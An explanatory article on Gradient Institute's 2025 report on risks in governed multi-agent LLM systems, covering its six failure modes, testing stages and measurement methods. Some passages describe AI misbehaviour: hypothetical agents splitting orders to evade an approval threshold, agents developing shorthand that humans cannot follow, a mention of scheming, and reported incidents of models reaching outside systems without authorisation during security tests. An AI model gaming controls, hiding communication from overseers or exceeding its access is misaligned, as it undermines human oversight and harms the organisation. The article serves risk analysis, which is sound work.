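# Gradient Institute's 2025 report on risk analysis for governed multi-agent LLM systems

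## Why the report was written, and for whom

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* is about how several AI agents in one organisation can fail together even when each is safe alone. It describes six failure modes, which are specific mechanisms by which a system can fail, and sets out techniques for estimating how likely each one is. Alistair Reid, Simon O'Callaghan, Liam Carroll and Tiberio Caetano wrote the report at Gradient Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Sydney. They dated it 29 July 2025 and posted it on the preprint server arXiv in August.

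Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote in *Risk analysis techniques for governed LLM-based multiagent systems* (2025) that it commissioned the study to better understand emerging AI risks for Australia. The department's news item on the release also gave a more practical aim, to help Australian organisations find better ways to assess and monitor the risks of general-purpose AI.

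Data61 (part of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency), the University of Sydney and the insurer IAG founded Gradient Institute, according to Electronics Online's *New institute to create ethically aware AI* (2018). The institute says it started in 2019 and stresses that it sells no AI products and has no shareholders. It works directly with regulators and with large users of AI, including financial institutions and insurers. That clientele probably explains why the report's vocabulary draws as much on corporate risk management as on AI research.

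### Agents in a governed environment

An LLM agent is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. The model only produces text, so the surrounding software turns that text into actions, such as a database query or an email, and feeds the results back to the model. Many agents run this as a loop, in which the model generates a plan, the software carries out a step, and the model revises the plan based on the result. This loop distinguishes an agent from what Reid and colleagues call an LLM workflow, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance and the model fills in some of them. An agent can handle more varied situations than a workflow, but is usually less predictable. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent "plans", they mean that its output would count as planning if it came from a person, and they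 make no claim that a human-like process produced it.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that can affect each other's information or actions. Reid and colleagues expect companies to acquire such systems piecemeal, and they illustrate this with the example of a new employee. Human resources has an agent that processes new hires, IT has one that grants access to computer systems, and finance has one that sets up payroll. Each department automated its own work for its own reasons. But the three jobs depend on one another, so letting the agents exchange messages directly looks like an obvious saving.

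"Governed" means that a single organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. Reid and colleagues list three assumptions behind the term: the agents share infrastructure, such as a messaging protocol; they are subject to common rules about access and resources; and they belong to a trusted network of authenticated participants. An agent may still encounter another that it has no record of, because a different business unit installed it. If an outside contractor owned the payroll agent and configured it independently, the new-employee case would fall outside the report.

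The authors thought the subject deserved its own report because putting agents under common control does not ensure that their work is coherent. "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents," Caetano said in the government's news item.

### Four canonical settings

Real deployments vary too much for one checklist, so the report defines four canonical settings, which are simplified arrangements that a reader can compare with a real system to judge which failure modes deserve the most attention. The settings differ in who can communicate with whom, how goals are divided, how and how often messages pass, whether the agents are specialised, and whether they keep memory between tasks.

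The simplest setting is a single agent that carries out a task from end to end, such as booking a trip. Reid and colleagues include it as a baseline because every multi-agent system inherits the faults of its agents.

In the second setting, a central orchestrator splits a task into pieces, hands them to specialised delegates and assembles the results. A research pipeline might work this way, with one delegate searching the literature, another summarising it and a third writing code. This gives the organisation a single point of control but also creates a bottleneck. Delegates generally lack information about the whole task, so it is hard for them to detect when the orchestrator has divided it badly.

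A collaborative swarm has no central agent. Its members share one goal, exchange messages constantly and divide the work among themselves, each bringing a different speciality or point of view. Gradient Institute suggests using swarms for open-ended problems, such as diagnosing a major infrastructure fault from several technical angles at once, but warns that constant conversation makes them prone to groupthink.

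The HR, IT and finance agents form a distributed autonomous task force. Each has its own ongoing job, keeps its own records and contacts the others only when it needs to. The agents may draw on the same limited resources, and meeting one department's objective may set back another's, even though nobody instructs the agents to compete. Reid and colleagues think this setting resembles many real deployments, in which departments independently install agents in the same environment.

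A table in the report rates each setting's exposure to the six failure modes. The single agent is exposed to only one, errors that spread from one step to the next, while the other three settings are exposed to all six to some degree. Exposure rises with the complexity of the setting and is greatest for the task force. The report gives no measurements to support these ratings, so they are best read as informed judgement about where to look first.

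### The intended readers and their share of the work

Reid and colleagues wrote for people who answer for AI systems inside organisations: system owners, executives and board members, and risk management practitioners. A system owner can match a planned deployment to one of the report's canonical settings to find out which failures to test for before launch. The main lesson for boards is that approving each agent separately does not amount to approving the combination. Reid and colleagues also warn that standardising on one model across a corporation or government, which may seem prudent to boards because it makes testing and control easier, exposes every agent to any flaw in that model. Risk practitioners get the most detailed material, a set of tests and measurements to add to their existing procedures. Gradient Institute's announcement, *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, presents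 these as tools to adapt rather than as a prescriptive framework. Reid and colleagues explain that the field has no mature standards to prescribe.

How far this help extends depends on a distinction in ISO 31000, the international guidelines on risk management, which divide risk assessment into three stages. Identification means working out what could happen. Analysis means establishing what one can measure about the likelihood and impact of each possibility. Evaluation means deciding whether the organisation can accept the risk or has to treat it (do something about it). In the new-employee case, a team might identify the risk that the HR agent passes on the wrong job title and the IT agent then grants the wrong access. Analysis would involve estimating how often this happens, perhaps from repeated trial runs. Someone in authority would then have to decide whether that rate is tolerable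 for the systems in question, and whether a person should approve each grant of access.

Reid and colleagues cover risk identification and analysis and leave the later stages to the organisation, because those decisions depend on the particular deployment and on how much risk the organisation is willing to bear. Analysis in ISO 31000 covers both likelihood and impact, but they concentrate on likelihood and treat severity as too dependent on context. They offer questions about impact rather than a method for measuring it: how widely a harm could spread, how fast it would develop, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it would set off other harms. A reader who works through the report will therefore have estimates of how often things go wrong, but will still need to work out how severe each failure would be.

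Summaries of the report can blur this boundary. The six failure modes arise from the agents and their interaction, and a test with poor validity makes them harder to foresee. Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure and supports the conclusions drawn from it. The department's page about the report mistakenly gives a lack of validity as the cause of the failures. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, which summarised the report for a business audience, listed what it called Gradient's "key mitigation strategies". The report does contain general advice on mitigation, such as controlling what an agent can do by requiring human approval before it transfers money. But this advice appears in a closing discussion, and the report does not develop it into a plan for treating any particular risk. The law firm's emphasis suggests that business readers want the later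 stages at least as much as the earlier ones.

### What the authors set aside

The report covers only governed environments, which excludes open markets, business partners with their own agents, and outright adversaries. Reid and colleagues accept that these cases bring new strategic risks and further coordination problems. They chose the governed case as a foundation for studying the others because they think researchers should understand agents under one owner before agents under several.

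They also concentrate on what happens between agents, although they expect real deployments to include people as supervisors, colleagues and decision-makers. They chose this focus because, in their view, interactions between agents produce the risks peculiar to multi-agent systems, and they think many of their techniques would carry over to teams of people and agents. This leaves a sizeable gap. An attentive supervisor might catch the wrong job title before it reached the IT agent, while one who had come to trust the system might approve it without checking. The report's discussion does address the second possibility, warning of over-trust in automation and of staff losing the skills they would need to step in.

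The report's most debatable choice is to emphasise unreliable agents over deceptive ones. In 2025 the authors judged that most of the risk to organisations came from models that were not capable enough, through misunderstandings, lapses and poor coordination. They thought strategic deception of the people in charge mattered less for the time being. They limited this judgement to the models of the day and advised readers to follow research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals. Only one of their six failure modes, which concerns agents with partly conflicting goals, substantially covers agents that cause harm by being good at their jobs.

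Gradient Institute had little evidence from practice on which to base any of these choices. It acknowledged that data on real failures of agent systems was scarce, partly because companies have reputations to protect. It meant the report to come out before an accident happened, and saw "compelling reasons to expect one soon". The report therefore relied on other people's research for its evidence.

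### The research it built on

Two works from early 2025 matter most here. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a Cooperative AI Foundation report with 44 authors, is the broader of the two. It classifies failures by the agents' goals and by whether the agents are meant to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should compete, as when pricing programs in a market keep prices high. The report identifies seven risk factors behind these failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that the group has but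 no single member does), and multi-agent security.

One of their experiments shows how competent agents can fail together. They trained one model on the American convention that drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the results show that such a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Another experiment involved no clash of conventions or goals. GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, and after each round the experimenters checked how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. Accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

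Hammond and colleagues consider a single owner with several agents to be perhaps the most likely way for agents to share a goal in practice. In the Gradient report, Reid and colleagues consider only that case. Hammond and colleagues built their three main categories, miscoordination, conflict and collusion, around agents that pursue objectives competently, and covered incompetence under the risk factors. Reid and colleagues focus on incompetence and treat those three categories as possible results of a single failure mode, conflicting goals. Including that failure mode usefully corrects the assumption that agents with one owner share one goal, since a finance agent and an HR agent can serve the same company and still work to different targets.

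The change in emphasis could make the report outdated. Hammond and colleagues expected miscoordination to ease as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but thought that conflict and collusion might get worse. If they are right, better models should reduce many of the failures that Reid and colleagues discuss most, and may worsen the one that Reid and colleagues treat as an exception.

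The second work, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), examines empirically why teams of agents often do little better than simpler systems on popular benchmarks. The researchers studied execution traces, the full records of what the agents in a system wrote and did during a task. From 150 traces, expert annotators identified 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the finished work. The annotators agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers then built an LLM judge by prompting OpenAI's o1 to classify the traces, and it reached a kappa of 0.77 against the experts. The resulting dataset holds more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, on coding, mathematics and general tasks.

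Reid and colleagues, who worked from an April 2025 version of the study, cite it for the ways in which poor communication derails a team, such as duplicated effort and incompatible strategies. They also recommend its procedure for checking an LLM judge against human annotators. Their scope is narrower than the study's, focusing mainly on interactions between agents and giving less space to faults in a system's design. Traces of agents solving coding or mathematics problems, which have one goal and an end point, offer little evidence about a task force whose members run for months on separate goals. For that setting, the one closest to the HR, IT and finance agents, Reid and colleagues had to rely largely on negotiation games, simulations and invented business cases.

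## The six ways a group of safe agents can fail

The report's central claim is that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group. In InnovationAus' *Multi-agent AI ratcheting up adoption and risk*, Alistair Reid, who led the study, compared agents with staff, saying that "a well-functioning team requires more than competent individuals".

Reid and colleagues give two reasons for the claim. First, interaction changes how often familiar failures occur. An agent's occasional mistake does more damage when other agents act on it, but several agents that vote on an answer can correct one another's errors. Second, interaction creates failures that a lone agent cannot have. Two agents can misunderstand each other or compete for the same budget, and testing either one alone would miss this.

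Several features of multi-agent systems contribute to both effects. The number of possible outcomes grows exponentially as agents are added, and each agent has only part of the relevant information. Agents are also poor at judging whether another agent's work is reliable. They adapt to one another, so an arrangement that worked for months can break down when one of them changes. Gradient Institute advises re-testing any agent after a software update. Early mistakes are hard to undo because later work builds on them.

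### Cascading reliability failures

A cascade starts with one agent's mistake. Language models have uneven abilities and are often weak where a person would not expect it. A model may solve expert programming problems but botch a basic web page. Its performance can also change with small differences in the wording of a prompt, deteriorate as a conversation gets longer, and vary between identical runs because the software picks words partly at random. An agent that has worked well for weeks can therefore make a crude error without warning.

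The error becomes a cascade when other agents accept it. A person might query an odd figure from a colleague, but an LLM agent typically treats what it receives as a sound basis for its own work. In the report's example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". The procurement agent places rush orders for ten times the material needed. The production agent now has the forecast and a confirmation that materials are on the way, so it rearranges the factory and books overtime. The logistics agent books trucks and reserves warehouse space in three states. By the time managers notice, the company has committed millions. The error is harder to spot by the production step because the procurement step has produced what looks like independent support for it.

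A chain of individually reliable steps can still be unreliable. As an illustration, suppose five agents each get their step right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, nobody checks the work, and any error spoils the result. The chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%. With ten steps, success falls to about 60%. In the five-step chain, catching half the errors at each step would raise the success rate from 77% to about 88%.

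The same arithmetic applies to one agent that carries out all five steps, which is consistent with the report's assessment that single agents are also highly exposed to this failure mode. The report adds that LLM workflows, which have fixed steps, can suffer similar cascades. The calculation leaves out how the cost of an error grows along the chain. For example, a wrong number in a forecast costs little until somebody buys materials based on it.

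### Inter-agent communication failures

Agents can also fail by misunderstanding each other, even when they all have their facts right. Natural language is often ambiguous and conveys uncertainty badly. If one agent tells another to "set the counter", the second may choose the wrong counter or value, and it may invent the missing details where a person would ask for them. Agents also sometimes ignore messages or lose track of earlier ones.

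Agents can even treat a restriction as an instruction. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 incident in which xAI told its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok appeared to take this as a directive to be politically incorrect.

The report's main example is a hypothetical power cut. A grid management agent correctly reports that a substation is "stable", which to an engineer means that it is within acceptable technical limits, but the substation is still too fragile to carry a full load. A public communications agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed", as people in public relations normally would, and tells residents to resume normal use. Thousands of appliances come on at once and cause a second, worse blackout.

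This kind of failure is more likely in long chains of messages because small distortions accumulate, as they did when GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote news articles in the experiment by Hammond and colleagues. It is also more likely in decentralised systems, where no agent has the whole picture and the agents have to build a common understanding as they go. Reid and colleagues add that, in the longer term, agents that communicate only with each other may develop a shorthand that their human supervisors cannot follow.

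### Monoculture collapse

Organisations often use several agents, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This works less well if the agents share a language model, because they tend to share its blind spots. A single unusual case or malicious prompt can make them all fail at once, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look reliable.

Reid and colleagues regard a shared model as the status quo, since maintaining several models costs more and makes a system less predictable. Buying models from different suppliers only partly solves the problem, because most large models have similar architectures, learn from overlapping web text, and go through similar later training based on human feedback.

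In the report's example, a company builds a fraud detection system from five agents that monitor transactions, analyse patterns, score risk, check compliance and issue alerts. All five are versions of one base model, each given some extra training (fine-tuning) for its job. Fraudsters discover a form of wording that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraud continues until human auditors find the pattern.

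As a second illustration, suppose that each of five detectors misses 10% of frauds, and that a fraud succeeds only if all five miss it. With independent errors, 0.1⁵ of frauds succeed, or 1 in 100,000. With identical errors, 1 in 10 succeed, so the four extra detectors add nothing. Even if the five acted as a single detector on only one tenth of frauds and independently on the rest, about 1 in 100 would succeed.

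Real systems probably fall between the extremes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The correlation for each pair of models was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Forecasting differs from fraud detection, and the training data may have included some of the answers. Still, the result suggests that mixing suppliers provides less independence than a buyer might expect.

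Shared errors do not always come from a shared model, however. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, shows that the amount of monoculture researchers find depends on how they assume independent models would behave and on which models and questions they compare. Some questions are hard for every model. If one fraud in ten were undetectable by any method, five detectors with nothing in common could also all miss 1 in 10. The figure of 1 in 100,000 assumes that every fraud is equally hard to detect, which is unlikely.

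### Conformity bias

Conformity bias develops as agents exchange messages, whereas monoculture is already present because of how an organisation builds its agents. One agent makes a mistaken claim, others repeat or elaborate on it, and the growing agreement puts more pressure on the rest to go along. The group can become firmly committed to a claim that no member was very confident in at the start.

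Reid and colleagues link this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to at the expense of accuracy. A false claim is more likely to spread when it is worded fluently and confidently, or when the agents are instructed to reach a consensus. The risk is greater when the agents cannot check claims against the facts, or when none of them has been assigned to act as critic. It can also affect votes if the agents can see how the others have voted.

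In the example, a panel of agents at a consulting firm is planning a product launch. One agent with a strong bias towards aggressive social media campaigns takes the lead early. The others follow it and drop alternatives such as trade shows and partnerships with other businesses. The resulting plan neglects the channels that would have suited the product best.

One way to tell monoculture from conformity is to consider what each agent would have answered alone. Under monoculture, they would all have made the same mistake, whereas under conformity, some would have been right but changed their answers after hearing from the others. Hiding the agents' votes from one another can reduce conformity but doesn't remove a blind spot they all share. Using different models may reduce shared blind spots, but models from different companies can still defer to each other.

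### Deficient theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to model what others know, want and are likely to do. Reid and colleagues say agents need it to coordinate. An agent that lacks it may fail to pass on information another agent needs, or to ask for help from one that has the right tool. Two agents may do the same job while another job goes undone. These problems matter most in decentralised systems, where no agent can see the whole task.

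The authors suggest that the capability may also be unstable. An agent's model of its peers can change between interactions as the language model reprocesses its stored memories. An agent may also appear to coordinate well because it reproduces common interaction patterns from its training, and then fail when another agent departs from the pattern.

In the report's example, a retailer's forecasting agent detects a viral trend for retro games consoles and predicts a 300% surge in demand. It sends the forecast to two other agents at the same time. The stock agent places huge orders, assuming prices will stay the same. The pricing agent raises prices by 250% to profit from the surge. Demand collapses just as the consoles arrive, leaving the retailer with warehouses full of them. Both agents responded sensibly to the same forecast, but neither accounted for the other's response.

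### Mixed motive dynamics

The last failure mode arises when agents have goals that partly conflict. Each agent may do its own job well and harm the organisation by doing so. Reid and colleagues say these agents "fail competently", unlike the unreliable agents behind many of the other failures.

Two agents at another retailer show how this happens. One must keep products available, so when a product occasionally sells out, it orders enough stock for three months. The other must minimise the money tied up in unsold goods, so it delays the orders. The first agent starts marking every order as "critical". The second then requires the chief financial officer's approval for any order over $10,000, so the first splits its large orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortages and excess stock.

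This example also exposes a weakness in the report's general advice on mitigation, which recommends this kind of approval requirement. A spending threshold limits the damage from an agent's mistakes, but it is less effective when the agent's target rewards getting around it, unless the organisation also monitors the agent's total spending.

Mixed motives are more dangerous when agents interact over a long period, because they have time to adapt to each other's strategies, and when performance measures poorly reflect what the organisation wants. Agents may leave work to others or withhold information. The authors expect the risk to grow as agents get better at pursuing their individual objectives.

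### Exposure in each setting

Reid and colleagues rate how exposed each of the four canonical settings is to each of the six failure modes. Here, "high" stands for the star in their table ("high exposure"), "some" for the dot ("exposure"), and a dash for a blank cell.

| Failure mode | Single agent | Orchestrator with delegates | Collaborative swarm | Distributed task force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
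| Cascading reliability failures | High | High | High | High |
| Inter-agent communication failures | – | High | High | High |
| Monoculture collapse | – | High | High | High |
| Conformity bias | – | Some | High | High |
| Deficient theory of mind | – | Some | High | High |
| Mixed motive dynamics | – | Some | Some | High |

The lower ratings for an orchestrator make sense because its delegates deal mainly with the orchestrator and have little chance to influence one another. The swarm and the task force differ only in their exposure to mixed motives, which fits the swarm's single shared goal.

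Other ratings are harder to justify. The authors say that conformity bias matters most where coordination depends on continuing interaction, yet they rate the task force as highly exposed even though its members communicate relatively rarely. The monoculture row has a more basic problem, because monoculture depends on which models the agents use, and the authors deliberately left model choice out of the features that define a setting. A swarm that uses several models should be less exposed than one that runs on a single model, but both get the same rating. System owners will need to assess for themselves how their choice of models affects this risk.

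### Standardisation and catastrophic risk

Reid and colleagues argue that these failures could be catastrophic even when one organisation controls every agent. Banks, energy providers, healthcare networks and government departments are likely to run large multi-agent systems internally, and a failure in one could affect millions of people. Common governance helps with some failure modes, but the basic difficulty of having many agents interact in a complex environment remains.

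It can even make matters worse if it leads an organisation to standardise on one model, because any flaw in that model then becomes a weakness of the whole network. The report gives the example of financial analysis agents that all make the same mistaken trades, which could harm the firm and destabilise part of a market.

The underlying idea is older than LLM agents. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces it to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker while its correlated errors make society worse off. Their decision-makers are separate, whereas an organisation that owns all the agents suffers more of the harm from correlated errors, so it has a stronger reason to diversify them. It may still give too little weight to harm to customers or the wider market.

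Reid and colleagues show that a catastrophe is possible if an organisation mismanages a deployment in a critical setting, but they do not estimate how likely that is. Their argument also does not imply that every organisation should mix its models. Each extra model needs its own testing and maintenance, and the forecasting results suggest that the gain in independence may be modest. The case for mixing models is strongest where agents are supposed to check each other's work.

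### How well the list holds up

All six business cases in the list are invented, and the authors ran no experiments of their own, so the cases can explain how these failures might happen but not how often they do. Some of the cases also leave out safeguards that a company might well have. For example, a purchasing system that held back any order ten times the usual size would have stopped the factory's cascade at the second step.

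This objection is not a serious problem for the central claim, which is only that safe agents can form an unsafe system. One demonstration is enough to support that claim, and the emergency-vehicle simulations by Hammond and colleagues nearly provide one. The objection is more serious for the list of six failures, because risk managers may take the list as a guide to which failures are most likely.

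The categories also overlap. The stock and pricing agents' failure could count as mixed motives, since one agent was meant to maximise margins and the other to meet demand. The authors' classification seems slightly better, because the outcome served neither goal and each agent would probably have acted differently if it had known the other's plan. The substation case is just as ambiguous, because the grid agent failed to anticipate how its message would be understood, which the authors list as a sign of deficient theory of mind.

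The list of six failure modes mixes causes with effects. A cascade is a sequence of events, and monoculture is a design feature that can make one more likely, because agents with the same blind spots are less able to notice each other's errors. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) later reclassified monoculture and conformity bias as risk factors that contribute to other failures. Under the original list, one incident can belong under several headings, so adding up separate estimates for the six failure modes would count some incidents more than once.

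The authors anticipated much of this criticism. They acknowledged the shortage of public data on real failures, but wrote that organisations should not wait for more before managing the risks. They offered the six failure modes as a starting point and said that neither the list nor the practices around it was mature. That is a fair defence of publishing the list, though it leaves open whether these are the six failures that matter most. Evidence from practice was still limited in mid-2026, when the authors had yet to see an organisation deliberately connect agents from different business functions, as in their example of HR, IT and finance.

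## How the report proposes to measure the risks

Organisations have few recorded failures to count, so they have to estimate most of these risks from tests. Reid and colleagues therefore first consider how far anyone can trust tests of multi-agent systems. Most benchmarks are narrow, while a company may use an agent for almost any task. Researchers also understand too little about a language model's inner workings to predict its behaviour from them. Intuitions about people are a poor guide to a model's behaviour because its abilities are so uneven.

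### Five kinds of validity

Whether a test is valid depends on the conclusion someone draws from it. A bargaining game might be a valid way to compare how two models bargain, but not to predict how a purchasing agent will treat suppliers. Reid and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity, taken from *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues. The examples below are adapted from theirs.

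| Kind of validity | What it requires | How a multi-agent test could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers all the relevant cases. | A simulation of teamwork never puts the agents under time pressure or gives them unequal information. |
| Criterion | The results agree with a trusted standard or with real outcomes. | A team of coding agents does well on basic tasks, but this does not predict its success on the harder ones it will face in deployment. |
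| Construct | The test measures the abstract quality that it is meant to measure. | A tester measures coordination by counting messages that express agreement, although agents can agree and still get in each other's way. |
| External | The results carry over to other settings. | An agent is greedy in a stylised two-player game but not in a complex negotiation over real resources. |
| Consequential | The testers consider what will happen if people rely on the results and they are wrong. | A company deploys its agents because of a good benchmark score, but the benchmark missed a critical failure mode. |

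Criterion validity is especially hard to establish before launch because there are no real outcomes yet to compare with the test results. Construct validity is easy to neglect because a convenient measure produces a number whether or not it captures the intended concept. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) notes that AI evaluators still give construct validity limited attention, and cites earlier work by Jacobs and Wallach showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets.

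No single test is likely to do well on all five counts. Reid and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of evidence and checking whether they agree.

### Four stages of testing

The report proposes gathering this evidence in four stages, each exposing the organisation to more potential harm than the last. Testers first put the agents through simplified scenarios to get early clues about how they interact. They then move the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with realistic constraints. The third stage is a pilot, in which the agents do real work on a small scale with extra safety controls and closer human supervision. The last stage is full deployment, with monitoring for known failures and some way to discover unknown ones, such as user feedback.

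A system should not move to the next stage if evidence that it is reliable and safe at the current one is lacking, or if a result conflicts with earlier ones. For example, if the IT agent in the new-employee case grants the wrong access once in 500 simulated hires but once in 50 in the sandbox, the team should find out why before giving the agent access to real accounts. Reid and colleagues set no pass marks. A team that wants the stages to work as barriers would do well to set its limits before it sees the results, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad one.

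A pilot can also make a system look safer than it is, because people who supervise it closely may fix coordination problems without noticing. Those problems return once people supervise less closely.

The sandbox's isolation also needs testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, paused its own highest-risk cyber tests after a separate incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing only after tightening internet controls, introducing real-time monitoring and reconsidering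 how it designs its tests. These were security tests rather than trials of office agents, but AISI's pause shows what stopping between stages can involve.

### The tools

Reid and colleagues call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment. The real agents run in a virtual environment, with the same models, prompts, tools and memory that they will have in use. Static tests with single prompts are not enough because an agent's behaviour depends on its history, including every message it has received. Simulation also allows experiments that would be reckless in a live system, such as cutting off communication, adding agents until the system's behaviour changes abruptly, or introducing one that malfunctions.

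Testers have to repeat each simulation many times, since identical starting conditions can lead to different results. They should also reword the agents' prompts without changing the meaning, to see whether the outcome depends on trivial details. Greater realism helps only up to a point, because a detailed simulation may resemble businesses in general but still be hard to calibrate to a particular one.

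Simulations and live systems both produce observational data, such as messages, action logs, and the agents' stored plans and written reasoning. The reasoning needs careful interpretation because a model can give a plausible explanation that does not reflect how it arrived at its action. The clearest sign is when an agent writes that it will do one thing and then does another.

Much of this data is text, usually too much for people to read. An LLM judge, a separate model prompted to classify what the agents wrote, is faster and cheaper than human review but has the usual weaknesses of language models. Reid and colleagues advise testing the judge against a human-annotated sample, and retesting it whenever the tasks, the models or the connections between agents change.

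The judge is meant to match human assessments with high accuracy, but accuracy can mislead when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 conversations contain a misunderstanding. A judge that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would miss all 100. A judge that detected 90 of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the other conversations would be about 95% accurate, but it would flag 585 conversations in total, so counting its flags would overestimate the failure rate almost sixfold.

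Measurements also need a baseline. The report suggests comparing a multi-agent system with a single agent, a human team, the best possible result (if it can be calculated), and the system's own performance at launch. The comparison with a single agent can show that the extra agents add nothing.

In red teaming, testers deliberately search for failures. They might give agents contradictory goals, withhold important facts from one of them or make a tool unavailable at random. Reid and colleagues prefer this to waiting for a rare failure to turn up in ordinary simulations. They also want red teams to be independent of developers, or at least to have incentives to find real problems, because developers have deadlines. But a red team's success rate is weak evidence of how often a failure will occur in normal use, because the team chose the conditions to provoke it.

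For individual agents, the report recommends benchmarking capabilities in three steps. The organisation identifies which abilities matter for each agent's role, measures them with suitable tests, and varies the conditions to see whether the scores stay consistent.

### The safety factor

Agents may fail more often in deployment than in a simulation. To allow for this, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate, *p*, by a safety factor, *n*. If 2 of 1,000 simulated runs fail, *p* is 0.2%. With an *n* of 5, the estimated failure rate in deployment is 1%.

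The formula is not useful if no runs fail, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero. A tester can instead start from the highest failure rate that is reasonably consistent with the results. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 1,000, so 0.3% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Multiplying this bound by 5 gives 1.5%.

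The figure for no failures (1.5%) is higher than the figure for two failures (1%) because the first is based on an upper bound and the second on a best estimate. The upper bound for two failures in 1,000 runs is about 6.3 in 1,000, which becomes roughly 3.1% after the same multiplication.

The upper bound accounts only for chance in the simulated runs, so the safety factor has to cover every difference between the simulation and the real world. Choosing the factor is largely a matter of judgement, because Reid and colleagues say only that it should be smaller for well-validated simulations of constrained environments and larger for complex ones. With two failures in 1,000 runs, a factor of 2 implies 40 failures in 10,000 tasks, and a factor of 20 implies 400.

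A pilot could provide some evidence of how much to adjust the simulated failure rate. If 6 in 1,000 pilot tasks failed, compared with 2 in 1,000 simulated ones, the ratio would suggest multiplying the simulated rate by a factor of about 3. This is a rough guide because the counts are so small, and closer supervision during the pilot could make the factor look smaller than it is. The adjustment also can't correct for a simulation that leaves out the event that triggers the failure.

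### One case from start to finish

For its fullest worked example, the report returns to the manufacturer whose forecasting agent misread "10.5K units" as "105K units". The analysis starts with the abilities that would have prevented the losses. The forecasting agent has to read charts correctly. The procurement and production agents have to notice that an order is ten times the usual size, and the logistics agent has to check whether the factory could physically produce that much.

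The testers then build a set of business reports with many kinds of bar chart, varying the colours, axis scales, label positions and image quality. The agent's accuracy on this set is its baseline. They use records of past orders to test how well the other agents spot anomalies.

The report's next test looks for the specific weakness by giving the forecasting agent one number in several formats ("105K", "105,000", "105 000" and "105.000,00") and measuring the error rate for each. The list omits "10.5K", the label the agent originally misread, which illustrates how easily a test can lack content validity.

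The testers then insert the false figure of 105K into a sandboxed copy of the whole system and add up the resulting spending on materials, overtime and transport. Reid and colleagues call the result a measure of the system's "consequential validity". They use the term loosely, because validity is a property of tests, and this experiment measures how much damage an error does.

Finally, the testers give the faulty plans to a supply chain manager and time how long the manager takes to trace them to the original figure. A long search would mean the system is hard to oversee. But a manager in such a test already has reason to look for a problem, whereas in the original story the costly delay came before anyone had noticed one.

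An organisation could combine these measurements into one estimate, though Reid and colleagues do not. Suppose the agent makes a tenfold error on one chart in 200, and the procurement agent lets a quarter of the resulting orders through. One chart in 800 would start a cascade. If each cascade cost $2 million, the expected loss would be $2,500 per chart, which the organisation could compare with the cost of having a person check each forecast.

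### Tests for the other failure modes

The main method for detecting communication failures is to search the agents' conversations for ambiguous terms, ignored requests and missing information. In the power cut example, an LLM judge could flag the word "stable", and testers could record how often the communications agent asks what such terms mean. They could then check whether simulated blackouts are more common when it does not ask. Conversation logs are less helpful when agents misinterpret each other without any sign of confusion, or when an agent fails to send a message. In those cases, testers can ask each agent to describe the state of the task and compare the answers.

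Testing for monoculture involves giving every agent the same cases separately and measuring how similar their answers are. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the answers, and a value near 1 means they are almost the same. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. If all five fraud detectors classify a transaction as legitimate, the entropy is zero, and if they split three to two, it is about 0.97 bits. Entropy is also zero when all five are correct. The warning sign is agreement on wrong answers, so the test needs cases with known answers, including new kinds of fraud. Agents may also appear more diverse than they are because they express the same idea in different words.

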